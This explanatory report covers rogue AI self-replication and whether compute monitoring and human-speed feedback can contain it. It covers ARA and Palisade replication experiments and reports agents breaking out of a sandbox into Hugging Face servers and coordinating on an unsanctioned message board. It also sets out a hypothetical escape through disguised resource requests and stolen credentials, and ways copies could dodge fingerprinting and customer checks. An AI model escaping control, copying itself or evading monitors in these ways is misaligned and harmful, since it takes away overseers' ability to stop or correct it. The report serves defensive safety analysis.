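# Watching computing power and slowing AI to human speed as defences against rogue AI replication

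## What rogue replication is, and the two proposed countermeasures

Rogue replication is a scenario from AI safety research in which an AI system, acting outside the control of the people responsible for it, starts more copies of itself on computers that its developer does not control. It is one form of a broader problem, loss of control. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control in September 2026 as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An operator can usually switch off a single misbehaving program, but may be unable to switch off many copies scattered across other people's machines.

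Two proposed countermeasures rely on physical constraints. Copies need computers, so governments and cloud companies could monitor computing resources closely enough to find unauthorised copies. A rogue AI also has to act in a world where people answer emails the next day and courts take months, so its misbehaviour may unfold slowly enough for someone to notice and step in.

### What a copy needs in order to keep running

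The systems at issue are mostly large language models. A developer trains one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the weights as representing the model's knowledge. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run the model.

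Running a trained model to get output is called inference. It uses compute, meaning computing power, which engineers count in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute, but a copy is already trained and needs compute only for inference. Large models normally run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100. Small models can run on ordinary hardware, though slowly.

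Some companies keep their models' weights secret. Customers of a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude send it requests over the internet, so Anthropic can see misuse and ban accounts. Other developers publish the weights, and users run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor it. This difference is very important for replication because an open-weight model does not have to steal its weights to copy itself.

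A model alone only produces text. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains that an agent is a model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser, code execution or login credentials, and that it chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. An agent could conceivably copy itself, because copying files and starting programs are ordinary uses of such tools.

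Model weights do nothing until a computer runs them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts self-replication as complete only when the weights, the application code around them and the supporting software make up a working replica on another machine, without human supervision. To keep running, the replica needs a machine with enough memory and speed, electricity to power it, and nobody to shut it down. It also needs a network connection to act on the world or send its weights to other machines.

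A system could meet that last condition in roughly two ways, both described by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. Either the system pays for its own computing, or the people who are paying do not know it is there. To pay, it would need an income and a way past the checks that cloud companies make on new customers. To stay hidden, it could use a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that run without their owners' knowledge. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, compare this to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human input. An AI worm would carry its weights with it, or download them again from a public site,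 and run inference on the machines it had compromised.

Sources disagree about how much hardware a copy needs. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that today's most capable models require massive data centres just to run, and that very little infrastructure in the world could host them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, argues instead that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster nobody monitors. Serving millions of customers does take data centres, but running one copy takes far fewer machines, which explains part of the disagreement. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, are mostly concerned with much smaller models that could run on cheap household devices.

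### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and replication

Press coverage in 2026 used "rogue AI" for very different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) sorts them into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or by trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means escaping a sandbox, the closed-off environment in which a developer tests a model. An agent can do either without the other. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. This was an attempt to break in but not to break out, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access.

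Full escape is a larger step, in which the model itself, and not merely its messages and commands, runs on computers outside its developer's control. In replication, the escaped model also starts further copies, and those can start more. In insider infiltration, the AI stays within the company that built it and works against the company's wishes on its own accelerators, where monitoring of outside computers would never find it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined this possibility with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risk from agents that those companies use internally.

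In October, Sourbut counted breaking in and breaking out as having happened, and full escape and insider infiltration as still hypothetical. His running example covers both of the observed types. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke out of their sandbox and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also ran code on machines outside OpenAI, but this was evidently not full escape, because the models themselves were still running where OpenAI could reach them. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* notes that OpenAI began shutting the runs down once its monitoring had flagged them. ITWeb also compares the episode with a four-part standard for a self-sustaining agent, taken from a March paper by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley. Such an agent earns revenue, holds the money in a wallet whose keys it possesses, buys its own compute and replicates,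 none of which the July agents did.

In November, according to Hindustan Times, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the agents had come back from Hugging Face and taken control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. His description makes insider infiltration look less hypothetical than Sourbut allowed, but he was describing the same July events, so the difference lies in how to classify them. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a separate case, in which an agent wrote, but never ran, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Neither account describes a model running beyond its developer's reach, let alone replicating there. Replication has so far appeared in experiments, most recently in Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests in October.

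Some experts object to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Gulf News that the agents did exactly what their training had rewarded and that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, similarly told Live Science that an agent's autonomy begins with the tasks, credentials and access a human gives it. They may well be right about the causes, but the definition of a rogue AI depends on whether the people responsible still have control. A copy on a stranger's server is equally hard to switch off whether it got there through a strange goal, a poorly secured sandbox or a misread instruction.

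The cause does matter in one respect, because both countermeasures are weaker against a worm that has a person's help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and finds that the agents face additional barriers. A human accomplice can open a bank account, show a passport to a cloud company and answer the telephone. Both countermeasures rely on the AI having trouble with these tasks.

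### The 2023 paper on autonomous replication and adaptation

Most later work on the subject goes back to Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked at METR, until then known as ARC Evals, and introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. In their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

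- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into additional compute;
- set itself up on fresh machines, with its weights and the programs around them, and become better at what it does;
- notice that a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left stealing the weights off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if the weights had already leaked or been stolen. A leaked model below the threshold is a tool for whoever holds it, but above the threshold, they argued, one has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years of running time, including paying for more copies and possibly training more advanced successors. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) instead splits autonomous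 replication into exfiltration, in which a model steals its own weights and copies them to an outside server, and adaptation to the new environment. That is the more natural description for a closed model, but the exfiltration step doesn't apply to an open-weight model because its weights are already public.

In the 2023 experiments, the researchers built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, and gave each twelve tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. Others included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open model on a rented Amazon server, and obtaining a particular student's university password with a phishing email (the student had consented, and staff intercepted the messages). The researchers chose tasks easier than replication so that failure would be informative, since an agent that cannot install another model on one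 server is unlikely to be able to install itself on many.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the target and used what it found to write a personalised email. When a model refused a task, the staff replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement and let it continue, because they were testing ability. The results therefore don't indicate whether a model would try to replicate unprompted. Kinniment and colleagues also warned that their tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

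That generation has since arrived and been superseded. As late as February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing, and that they lacked the capacity for sustained autonomous operation. The second finding now looks outdated, because in July OpenAI's agents kept going for more than a week. ARA may also be the wrong threshold. Most adults could rent a server, so the bar is low by human standards, and *The Closing Window* concedes that some systems capable of ARA might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. The threshold marks the point at which switching a system off stops being simple, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the copies are.

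### How an escape might go, stage by stage

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders could detect a loss of control from public information, describes a hypothetical case step by step. An agent works inside an AI company's research systems. After a routine update to its reward function, the score that its training pushes it to raise, it begins to optimise for its own survival. Over several weeks it obtains extra compute by filing resource requests that look legitimate. It then uses compromised credentials to slowly copy its weights to an outside cloud service. It pays for more compute from cryptocurrency accounts funded by bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws.

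Each stage gives somebody a chance to notice. The company's records show who asked for accelerators and why. The weights are a very large file that has to cross the company's network boundary. Compromised credentials belong to a real customer, who will eventually see the bill. A bounty normally pays out only after someone confirms the flaw exists, which can take days or weeks however fast the agent writes its reports. Some of these chances depend on monitoring compute, and others on the people involved being slow.

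ITWeb is less reassuring, arguing that the means to earn money, hold it, buy compute and replicate can each be bought today, and that four procurement decisions separate a misbehaving test agent from one that nobody can switch off. This shows that a company could assemble such an agent if people with signing authority agreed to it. An agent without their approval would face more obstacles, such as the identity checks described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

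### The two countermeasures as one argument

Put together, the case for the two countermeasures runs as follows.

1. A copy of an AI system does nothing unless it runs on compute.
2. People can watch compute: who holds it, who rents it, where it is and how it is used.
3. To gain money, access or power, a rogue AI needs results from the real world, which it cannot work out entirely in advance.
4. Many of those results arrive only at human speed, that is, in the minutes to months that people and institutions take to reply, decide and act.
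5. So people have time to notice unauthorised copies, and to act against them, before the copies become too many or too powerful to stop.

Copies of a rogue AI clearly need compute, but it is far less certain that people can monitor it. Systematic monitoring, called compute surveillance, could include know-your-customer rules, which come from banking and require sellers to verify who customers are before serving them. It could also use metadata, which records payment, duration and traffic volume but not the content of the customer's work. These measures suit rented accelerators in large data centres but do little about hijacked television boxes.

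The claim about human speed covers only "many" activities, and copying is among those that human slowness restrains least. An email to a stranger may take a day to get an answer, but an attempt to break into a server or start a program on it succeeds or fails in seconds. Human slowness does restrain what the copies do afterwards, such as winning customers, recruiting helpers or building anything physical. Even there the protection is partial, because some harm requires no lasting gain in power. Kinniment and colleagues mention ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as a fairly low-tech threat that a large population of copies could scale up.

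Each half of the argument partly covers cases the other misses. Copies on hijacked devices may escape data-centre monitoring but still be detected when they start dealing with people. A copy that sits quietly on a rented server provokes no one and would show up only in the provider's records.

Slowing AI to human speed gives people more time to notice rogue replication, but does not ensure that they will. Whether they notice in time depends on the doubling time, which is how long the number of running copies takes to double, and the detection lag, which runs from the start of an unauthorised action until someone able to act on it knows. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If she is right, slowing AI may only lengthen the time that replication goes unnoticed.

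### Two senses of "dense real-world feedback at human speed"

The second countermeasure is sometimes called "dense real-world feedback at human speed", which is not an established term. Real-world feedback is information from people, institutions or physical processes about whether an action worked or was acceptable. It is dense when it comes after most steps of a long task rather than only at the end. The phrase has two senses, which support different claims.

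One is a natural limit, the time it takes to get results from the real world. An AI testing whether a sales pitch persuades, or whether a new material holds up under load, has to wait for buyers to respond or for the test to finish. Nobody has to design or enforce this delay, and it applies to a copy on a stolen server as much as to one in its developer's data centre. The limit is weaker the more the AI can learn from simulation or existing records instead.

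The other sense is a deliberate system of checks, in which people review an AI's steps at short intervals and can stop it. In a small example from the 2023 experiments, a human overseer checked that any action that would affect the real world was safe before the agent took it. Such checks work only where somebody has set them up, and an escaped copy no longer has an overseer reviewing its actions. It still faces outsiders' checks, such as a bank holding a suspicious transfer or a cloud company asking for identification.

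Feedback after every step gives an overseer more chances to catch a mistake, but it also helps a learning system improve faster, because the system can use each response to adjust its next attempt. A natural limit therefore holds best where responses from the world are slow and rare, while a system of checks needs them to be frequent.

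## The race between copying and shutting down

People can contain a rogue AI that copies itself only if they shut copies down faster than new ones start. In the simplest case, success depends on the doubling time and the average life of a copy.

### How long a copy can be allowed to live

Suppose the number of running copies doubles every T hours. If there are N0 copies at the start and nobody interferes, then after t hours there are

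N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

The same curve can take the form N = N0 × e^(bt), where b = ln 2 / T is the rate at which each copy produces new ones, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Now let people shut copies down at a constant average rate, so that a copy lives for L hours on average. They then remove a fraction 1/L of the running copies each hour, and the population changes at the rate

dN/dt = (ln 2 / T − 1/L) × N

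It shrinks only if 1/L is larger than ln 2 / T, or in other words if

L < T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 T

Put less formally, the average copy has to die before it has produced one successor.

If a rogue AI breaks into another machine every 50 minutes and doubles at that pace, the mean life of a copy must stay below about 72 minutes to stop the AI from spreading. That includes the time needed to notice the copy, work out what it is and switch it off. An AI that pays for its machines would probably grow more slowly. If a machine costs $1 an hour, the copy on it earns $1.33 an hour, and starting another copy costs $24 in deposits and fees, each copy needs three days to save enough. The doubling time is then three days, and the limit on mean life is about 4.3 days. A company with an ordinary security team could meet the 4.3-day limit but could hardly meet the 72-minute one.

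If copies' mean life is just under the limit, the population shrinks slowly. With a doubling time of three days and a mean life of four days, it takes five weeks to halve, compared with about two and a half days if the mean life is two days. Shutdowns that miss the limit still slow growth. With a mean life of six days, the population doubles every eleven days instead of every three.

The limit applies to the mean lifetime, which a few long-lived copies can raise substantially. Suppose people find and shut down 90% of copies after ten minutes, but the other 10% sit on neglected machines and run for 20 hours. The mean lifetime is then 129 minutes, long enough for a population to keep growing if its doubling time without shutdowns is 50 minutes.

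Removal also can't begin until somebody detects the copies. If detection takes ten days, one copy that doubles every three days becomes about ten copies. If it doubles every 50 minutes, the formula gives more copies than there are atoms in the observable universe, so something else must have stopped the growth long before the ten days are up.

The number of copies can't exceed K, the number of computers that are powerful enough to run the AI and open to it. If people clean these machines without fixing the weakness that let the AI in, the number of copies settles at K × (1 − T / (L × ln 2)), where T is the doubling time and L is the mean life of a copy. In the example with a doubling time of three days and a mean life of six, copies occupy 28% of the machines indefinitely. If people also fix the weakness on each machine they clean, K falls and the outbreak eventually ends.

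The equation also leaves out dormant copies. These produce no successors and attract no attention, so the running population can fall to zero while files that could restart it remain on disk. Nor does the equation cover agents that move without any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and send every request to an outside model, like those built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Copying the files takes seconds, but whoever runs the outside model can cut off every copy that uses it.

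### Palisade's replication experiment

The 50 minutes come from a laboratory experiment by Palisade Research, a security research organisation in the United States. It published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* in May 2026 after more than 1,000 runs. In each run, the researchers gave an agent one prompt with instructions to break into a particular server, obtain login details there and set up a working AI on it. No human helped after that. The researchers had built the servers for the experiment, each with a single, easy weakness and no defences. The agent knew the server's address but had to find the weakness itself. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered a test request.

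Three versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves in full. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead.

| Model | Weights it installed | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
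| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

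Press reports focused on the rise from 6% to 81%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes this as the success rate of self-replication, which slightly overstates the result because both figures come from Claude models installing another model's weights. The best rate for a model copying itself was 33%.

Better hacking also explains little of the rise. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 broke in about as reliably but usually produced a working copy. Within nine months, models had become much better at moving a large file and getting unfamiliar software to run, everyday technical work that AI companies train them to do anyway. A safety measure that restricted only hacking ability would not have covered these skills.

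The success rate depends on whether refused runs are counted. The largest Qwen model refused 77 of its 124 first-stage runs, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring what a model could do if it didn't refuse, and anyone who holds open weights can train the refusals away. But excluding them overstates what the models do as released. The experiment did not test whether a model would try to replicate without instructions. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

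Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. The researchers rented four machines from three providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It copied itself to the second machine, and each new copy then copied itself to the next until the researchers stopped the experiment at the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop, though The Decoder gives about 50 minutes.

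### Why a hop is not a doubling

The hop time equals the doubling time, T in the growth formula, only if every existing copy keeps attacking new machines at the same time and every attack works. In the chain, each copy had only one target, so each hop added one copy to the total. The number of running copies went from one to four in 161 minutes, which is two doublings at about 80 minutes each, and a third doubling would have needed four more hops.

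Most attacks failed, even in the laboratory. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, and the copy simply tries again, the doubling time is h × ln 2 / ln(1 + p), where h is the time per attempt and p is the success rate. With 50-minute attempts, the doubling time is just under an hour at a success rate of 81% and two hours at 33%. In separate tests of later hops, which started from copies that an agent had set up, the largest Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, against targets with different weaknesses. At 6%, the doubling time is about ten hours.

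Palisade's public simulator makes the most favourable assumptions for the AI, including an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the test. The Decoder reports that it projected 13,000 copies in twelve hours for Opus, a doubling roughly every 53 minutes. The researchers call this result an upper limit.

Outside the laboratory, an AI would first have to find its targets. Few internet-facing servers have suitable accelerators, and the Palisade researchers think the main bottleneck is probably finding ones that can be both reached and broken into. They did not test that step, and they did not test the AI against firewalls, intrusion detection or the other defences that real companies use. They also acknowledge that real web applications rarely expose login details the way theirs did. Each of these differences would lengthen T by an amount nobody has measured. The shortage of suitable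 servers could ease, since smaller models run on more kinds of machine, as Zhou and Freeman's work with household devices suggests.

Experts disagree about how visible the copying would be. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence doubts that the largest models could spread this way. The article also reports experts' view that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. Palisade's researchers agree that large transfers and new AI processes are detectable in principle, but they point out that such transfers are routine in companies that work with AI, and that their agents moved the weights by several methods. In a minority of runs, the agent instead downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face without being prompted to, and most monitoring would not distinguish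 this from an ordinary download. Both sides are probably right about different networks. A 119-gigabyte model file would be unusual on a hospital network, but a hospital is also less likely than an AI company to own an accelerator that could run it.

### What computer worms did

This race has happened many times with computer worms, and the spread of the early ones was measured well. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, doubling about every 37 minutes. By the simple rule, people would have had to clean infected machines within 53 minutes on average to stop it from growing. SQL Slammer, in January 2003, doubled about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute and reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. The corresponding limit is twelve seconds, which is too short for any human response.

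Microsoft had published fixes for both weaknesses about a month before Code Red and six months before Slammer, but many administrators hadn't installed them. Restarting a machine cleared either worm from its memory, but without the fix the machine could be reinfected as soon as it was back online.

In their 2003 study *Internet Quarantine*, David Moore, Colleen Shannon, Geoffrey Voelker and Stefan Savage simulated a worm much like Code Red and compared two ways of containing it. Defenders could identify each infected machine and block its address, or they could identify the worm's own data once and filter it everywhere. Blocking addresses worked only if defenders reacted within about 20 minutes of each infection, whereas filtering could start about two hours after the outbreak began. The researchers also found that either method had to cover nearly all the paths across the internet, and concluded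 that the response would have to be automatic.

The 20-minute figure matches the simple model. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine making ten random attempts a second finds its first victim after about 20 minutes on average. If defenders block it sooner, it usually infects no others. Filtering allows more time because defenders need to identify the worm only once, however many copies there are.

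AI copies may be harder to filter than the old worms, because a filter needs something that stays the same from copy to copy. The CleverHans Lab, a security research group, has built an experimental worm that uses language models to devise a separate attack for each machine. WannaCry, which spread to 150 countries in 2017, relied on a single weakness, and the lab contrasts its worm with traditional ones that a patch for one weakness can stop. Defenders could instead filter for the weights file, which every copy needs, by computing a fingerprint of it, but an exact fingerprint changes if a copy alters even one number in the file. They might then have to go back to the slower method of tracking down each copy separately.

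Large AI models take longer to copy than worms, which helps defenders. Slammer fitted into a single packet of about 400 bytes. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's tests is about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as large, and takes 16 minutes to send over an otherwise idle one-gigabit-per-second connection. An AI that carries its own weights of that size can't double its number of copies in seconds, but it might do so in an hour or two under ideal conditions. This is closer to Code Red's pace than Slammer's, but Code Red still spread too fast for people working by hand. Engineers have also proposed limiting how many new connections a machine can open, which would lengthen the doubling time.

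The worms are less encouraging about eradication. Patching after Code Red took weeks, and thousands of machines were still vulnerable after six. Conficker, a worm from 2008, lasted much longer. Security organisations took over the internet addresses through which its makers could have controlled it, and the makers abandoned it. Six years later, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten still counted nearly a million infected machines in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). They suspected that some internet providers no longer considered the worm threatening enough to justify a clean-up. A rogue AI would use far more memory and electricity than Conficker did, so owners would have more reason to notice it. Still, Conficker suggests that people stop looking for the remaining copies once those copies seem harmless.

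### Could rogue copies survive a hunt?

In 2024, contributors to two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, debated whether an AI could survive if people kept hunting it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who worked at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024) that AI safety researchers were neglecting the danger and that governments needed a nonproliferation treaty. Segerie thought the decisive question was whether an AI could steadily earn enough to pay for its computing. If it could, the number of copies would grow exponentially and then probably level off.

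Segerie was more worried about what would happen after that. He compared the result to an endemic virus. Copies could hibernate on local computers, people could download and relaunch the model, and a single surviving copy would be enough to restart the spread. He added that an AI might fine-tune itself slightly to defeat fingerprint checks. He put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% once an AI could fully adapt in this way. He gave no calculation for this figure, which rests partly on a further claim that selection would favour copies that resist shutdown.

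Richard Ngo, a researcher who then worked at OpenAI, disagreed. He thought such AIs would be "operating at the fringes of human society" and constantly fighting off attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less compute. Growth would not help them hide. Ngo wrote in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies* that "the more labor they have, the more detectable they are". He expected that people would struggle to stop an AI from raising money through crime, but could fairly easily stop it from spending that money on compute. He worried more about AI systems that companies deliberately deploy in sensitive work, with plenty of compute and no need to hide.

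Hjalmar Wijk, who works at METR, replied to Ngo that shutting down every rogue operation "might be quite tough". An AI with money could recruit people to buy accelerators in shops, or set up sham startups to order them, and Wijk described buying or renting them with hardly any identity checks. He imagined dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements, so that finding one would not expose the rest. Insurgencies and hacker networks have survived long campaigns against them this way. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also doubted that governments could easily lock down legitimate compute, because they would have to control who buys or rents ordinary eight-chip servers.

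Wijk did not expect rogue AIs to hold 5% of the world's accelerators or to compete with well-funded companies, and he said that survival alone would not make them capable of a takeover. He and Ngo disagreed less than their exchange suggests, because Ngo was mostly talking about growth and Wijk about the last few copies. In the simple model, people might keep the mean life of a copy below the limit across most of the world's accelerators and still never reach the cells that live longest.

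Ngo's argument assumes that people would try to shut rogue AIs down. One commenter on Segerie's post gave only about a 60% chance to a very cautious response, in which humanity hunted down all autonomous AIs. The commenter knew of no law against an autonomous AI existing if it otherwise obeyed the law, and removing one might require dozens of countries to agree. If the AIs did no obvious harm, there might be little political support for removing them. This seems a serious objection, and the case of Conficker is consistent with it.

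Another commenter thought that market competition would help limit replication. Companies will also run AI agents for profit, and competition among them should push the price of an agent's services down towards the cost of the compute. A rogue copy selling the same services would then have little or nothing left over to pay for a second copy. In the earlier example, an agent that earns $1.05 an hour instead of $1.33 needs 20 days rather than three to save $24. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that steals its compute or earns its money by crime.

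Segerie pointed out that a pause in AI development might leave rogue AIs free to catch up. Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict rogue AIs as well. That may not follow, because a pause could work by controlling a few companies and very large data centres, whereas a rogue AI needs only a few machines to keep running.

### Defenders with stronger models

The dispute resumed in 2026, by which time working demonstrations existed. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a LessWrong post by a user called Derelict, treated self-copying agents as a near-term problem. The main counterargument was that defenders would have better AI. The companies with the strongest models also control much of the compute that can run them, and they can use those models to find and fix weaknesses before a weaker model exploits them. Even an escaped frontier model would face a vast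 number of copies of itself, many doing security work for their owners.

The argument is also partly economic. Accelerators are expensive and can be rented out, so an owner loses money whenever a rogue AI uses one, which gives the owner a reason to investigate. If an AI openly took over a data centre, the owner would switch it off and reset everything. A stealthy AI could avoid that only by taking very little. On this view, rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the compute used for AI inference. Its proponents make this conditional, chiefly on AI companies securing their own systems and governments letting them deploy their strongest models for defence.

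Derelict replied that a worm only has to be good at breaking in, copying itself and hiding, and need not compete with frontier models, much as a biological virus can spread without being good at anything else. Derelict added that a worm steals the resources it attacks with, while defenders have to pay for theirs. Other critics asked how much of the promised defence was in place. One, who works in computer security, estimated that at least two in three companies could not withstand a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks, though he acknowledged that his customers often call him because somebody has already hacked them. He worried more about machines still running Windows XP than about weaknesses that only a frontier model could find.

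The July break-in at Hugging Face is awkward for the optimists because the agents started out inside one of the companies whose defences are supposed to be strongest. Wijk and Greenblatt, the two debaters from 2024, helped investigate it, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack on an unsanctioned message board. The optimists attribute the break-in to negligence that companies can correct, and they may be right. But their argument holds only if the correction comes before an open-weight model can do something similar, and if it reaches neglected machines as well as valuable ones.

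Even the 1% forecast would allow a large population of rogue AIs. The world has millions of AI accelerators, so 1% of them would be tens of thousands, and a single accelerator can run a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. Those copies would be far too weak to overtake the leading companies.

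## What cloud companies can see of their customers' computing

A rogue AI that pays for its machines becomes a customer of a cloud company, and cloud companies keep detailed records on their customers, which they need to send correct bills, catch fraud and keep the hardware running. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) sort these records into layers: who the customer is, what hardware the customer rented and for how long, how the chips and network links behave in use, and the customer's own code and data. They argue that cloud companies could use the outer layers to help governments oversee AI without reading anything confidential. But they had large AI developers in mind, and a rogue copy would be a very small customer.

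The paying copy from the earlier example is a good test case. It is a small open-weight model that runs on one rented accelerator costing $1 an hour, and it saves enough money to start another copy every three days.

### Identity and payment

Cloud companies typically hold a customer's name, billing address, card details and email address, and records of when the customer connects and from which devices and network addresses. The copy would have to supply all of this, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of it. If the copy paid with a stolen card, it would appear under the cardholder's name, and if it took over an existing account, it would have a genuine identity and perhaps years of paid bills behind it. The company cannot tell from these records whether a human is operating the account.

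Know-your-customer rules would require cloud companies to check what their customers claim. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed such rules for US cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, these companies could rent out advanced AI hardware without verifying anyone's identity. Under the scheme, a business customer would give its registered address, proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors. It would also give the names, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners (anyone who controls the business or holds at least a quarter of it). The cloud company would check these details against official registries and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those who were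 on a sanctions list or could not explain where their money came from.

Egan and Heim were mostly concerned with foreign militaries and developers of dangerous models. They mention replication only in a footnote, where they imagine an AI model behaving like a computer worm and seeking more compute. To guard against this, they say cloud companies should make sure that whoever rents the machines is a legitimate legal entity. This would be an obstacle for a copy without a human accomplice, which would need a forged document or a stolen identity. The question about beneficial owners is also aimed at sham companies like those Wijk described, although US financial regulators have had trouble with shell companies despite decades of practice.

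The main difficulty is that the full checks would apply only to customers using enormous amounts of computing. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which they estimated had cost $50 million. At $1 an hour, the copy would take about 5,700 years to spend that much. Egan and Heim chose a high threshold because a scheme that covered every AI model would collect too much information to be useful and would burden the whole industry.

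### Customer checks in US rules

The US government has considered checking small customers too. In 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify and record who opens accounts, as a measure against hacking. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called on cloud companies to report foreign customers who train very large models. The department proposed rules in January 2024. According to Heim and colleagues, the proposal as of that March would have required US cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small.

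This is a much better rule for finding a rogue copy than a $50 million threshold, but it was also the part that drew the most criticism. A US government advisory committee on telecommunications thought it would do little against cyber threats while raising privacy problems and making American cloud companies less competitive. It also would not have applied to American customers, so a copy that convincingly posed as a small US business might have avoided the check. Egan and Heim had suggested a compromise, with light identity checks for everyone and the full investigation only for the largest customers.

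Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Ansari considers identity checks technically straightforward for any one company. Coordination is harder, because a customer rejected by one company can try another company or another country, and a rogue copy needs only one company to accept it.

### Chip-hours and the bill

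A cloud company knows which chips it assigned to a customer and for how long, because it uses this information to calculate the bill. It also measures the data that moves in and out. Heim and colleagues consider billing records very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify, which makes them the most trustworthy records.

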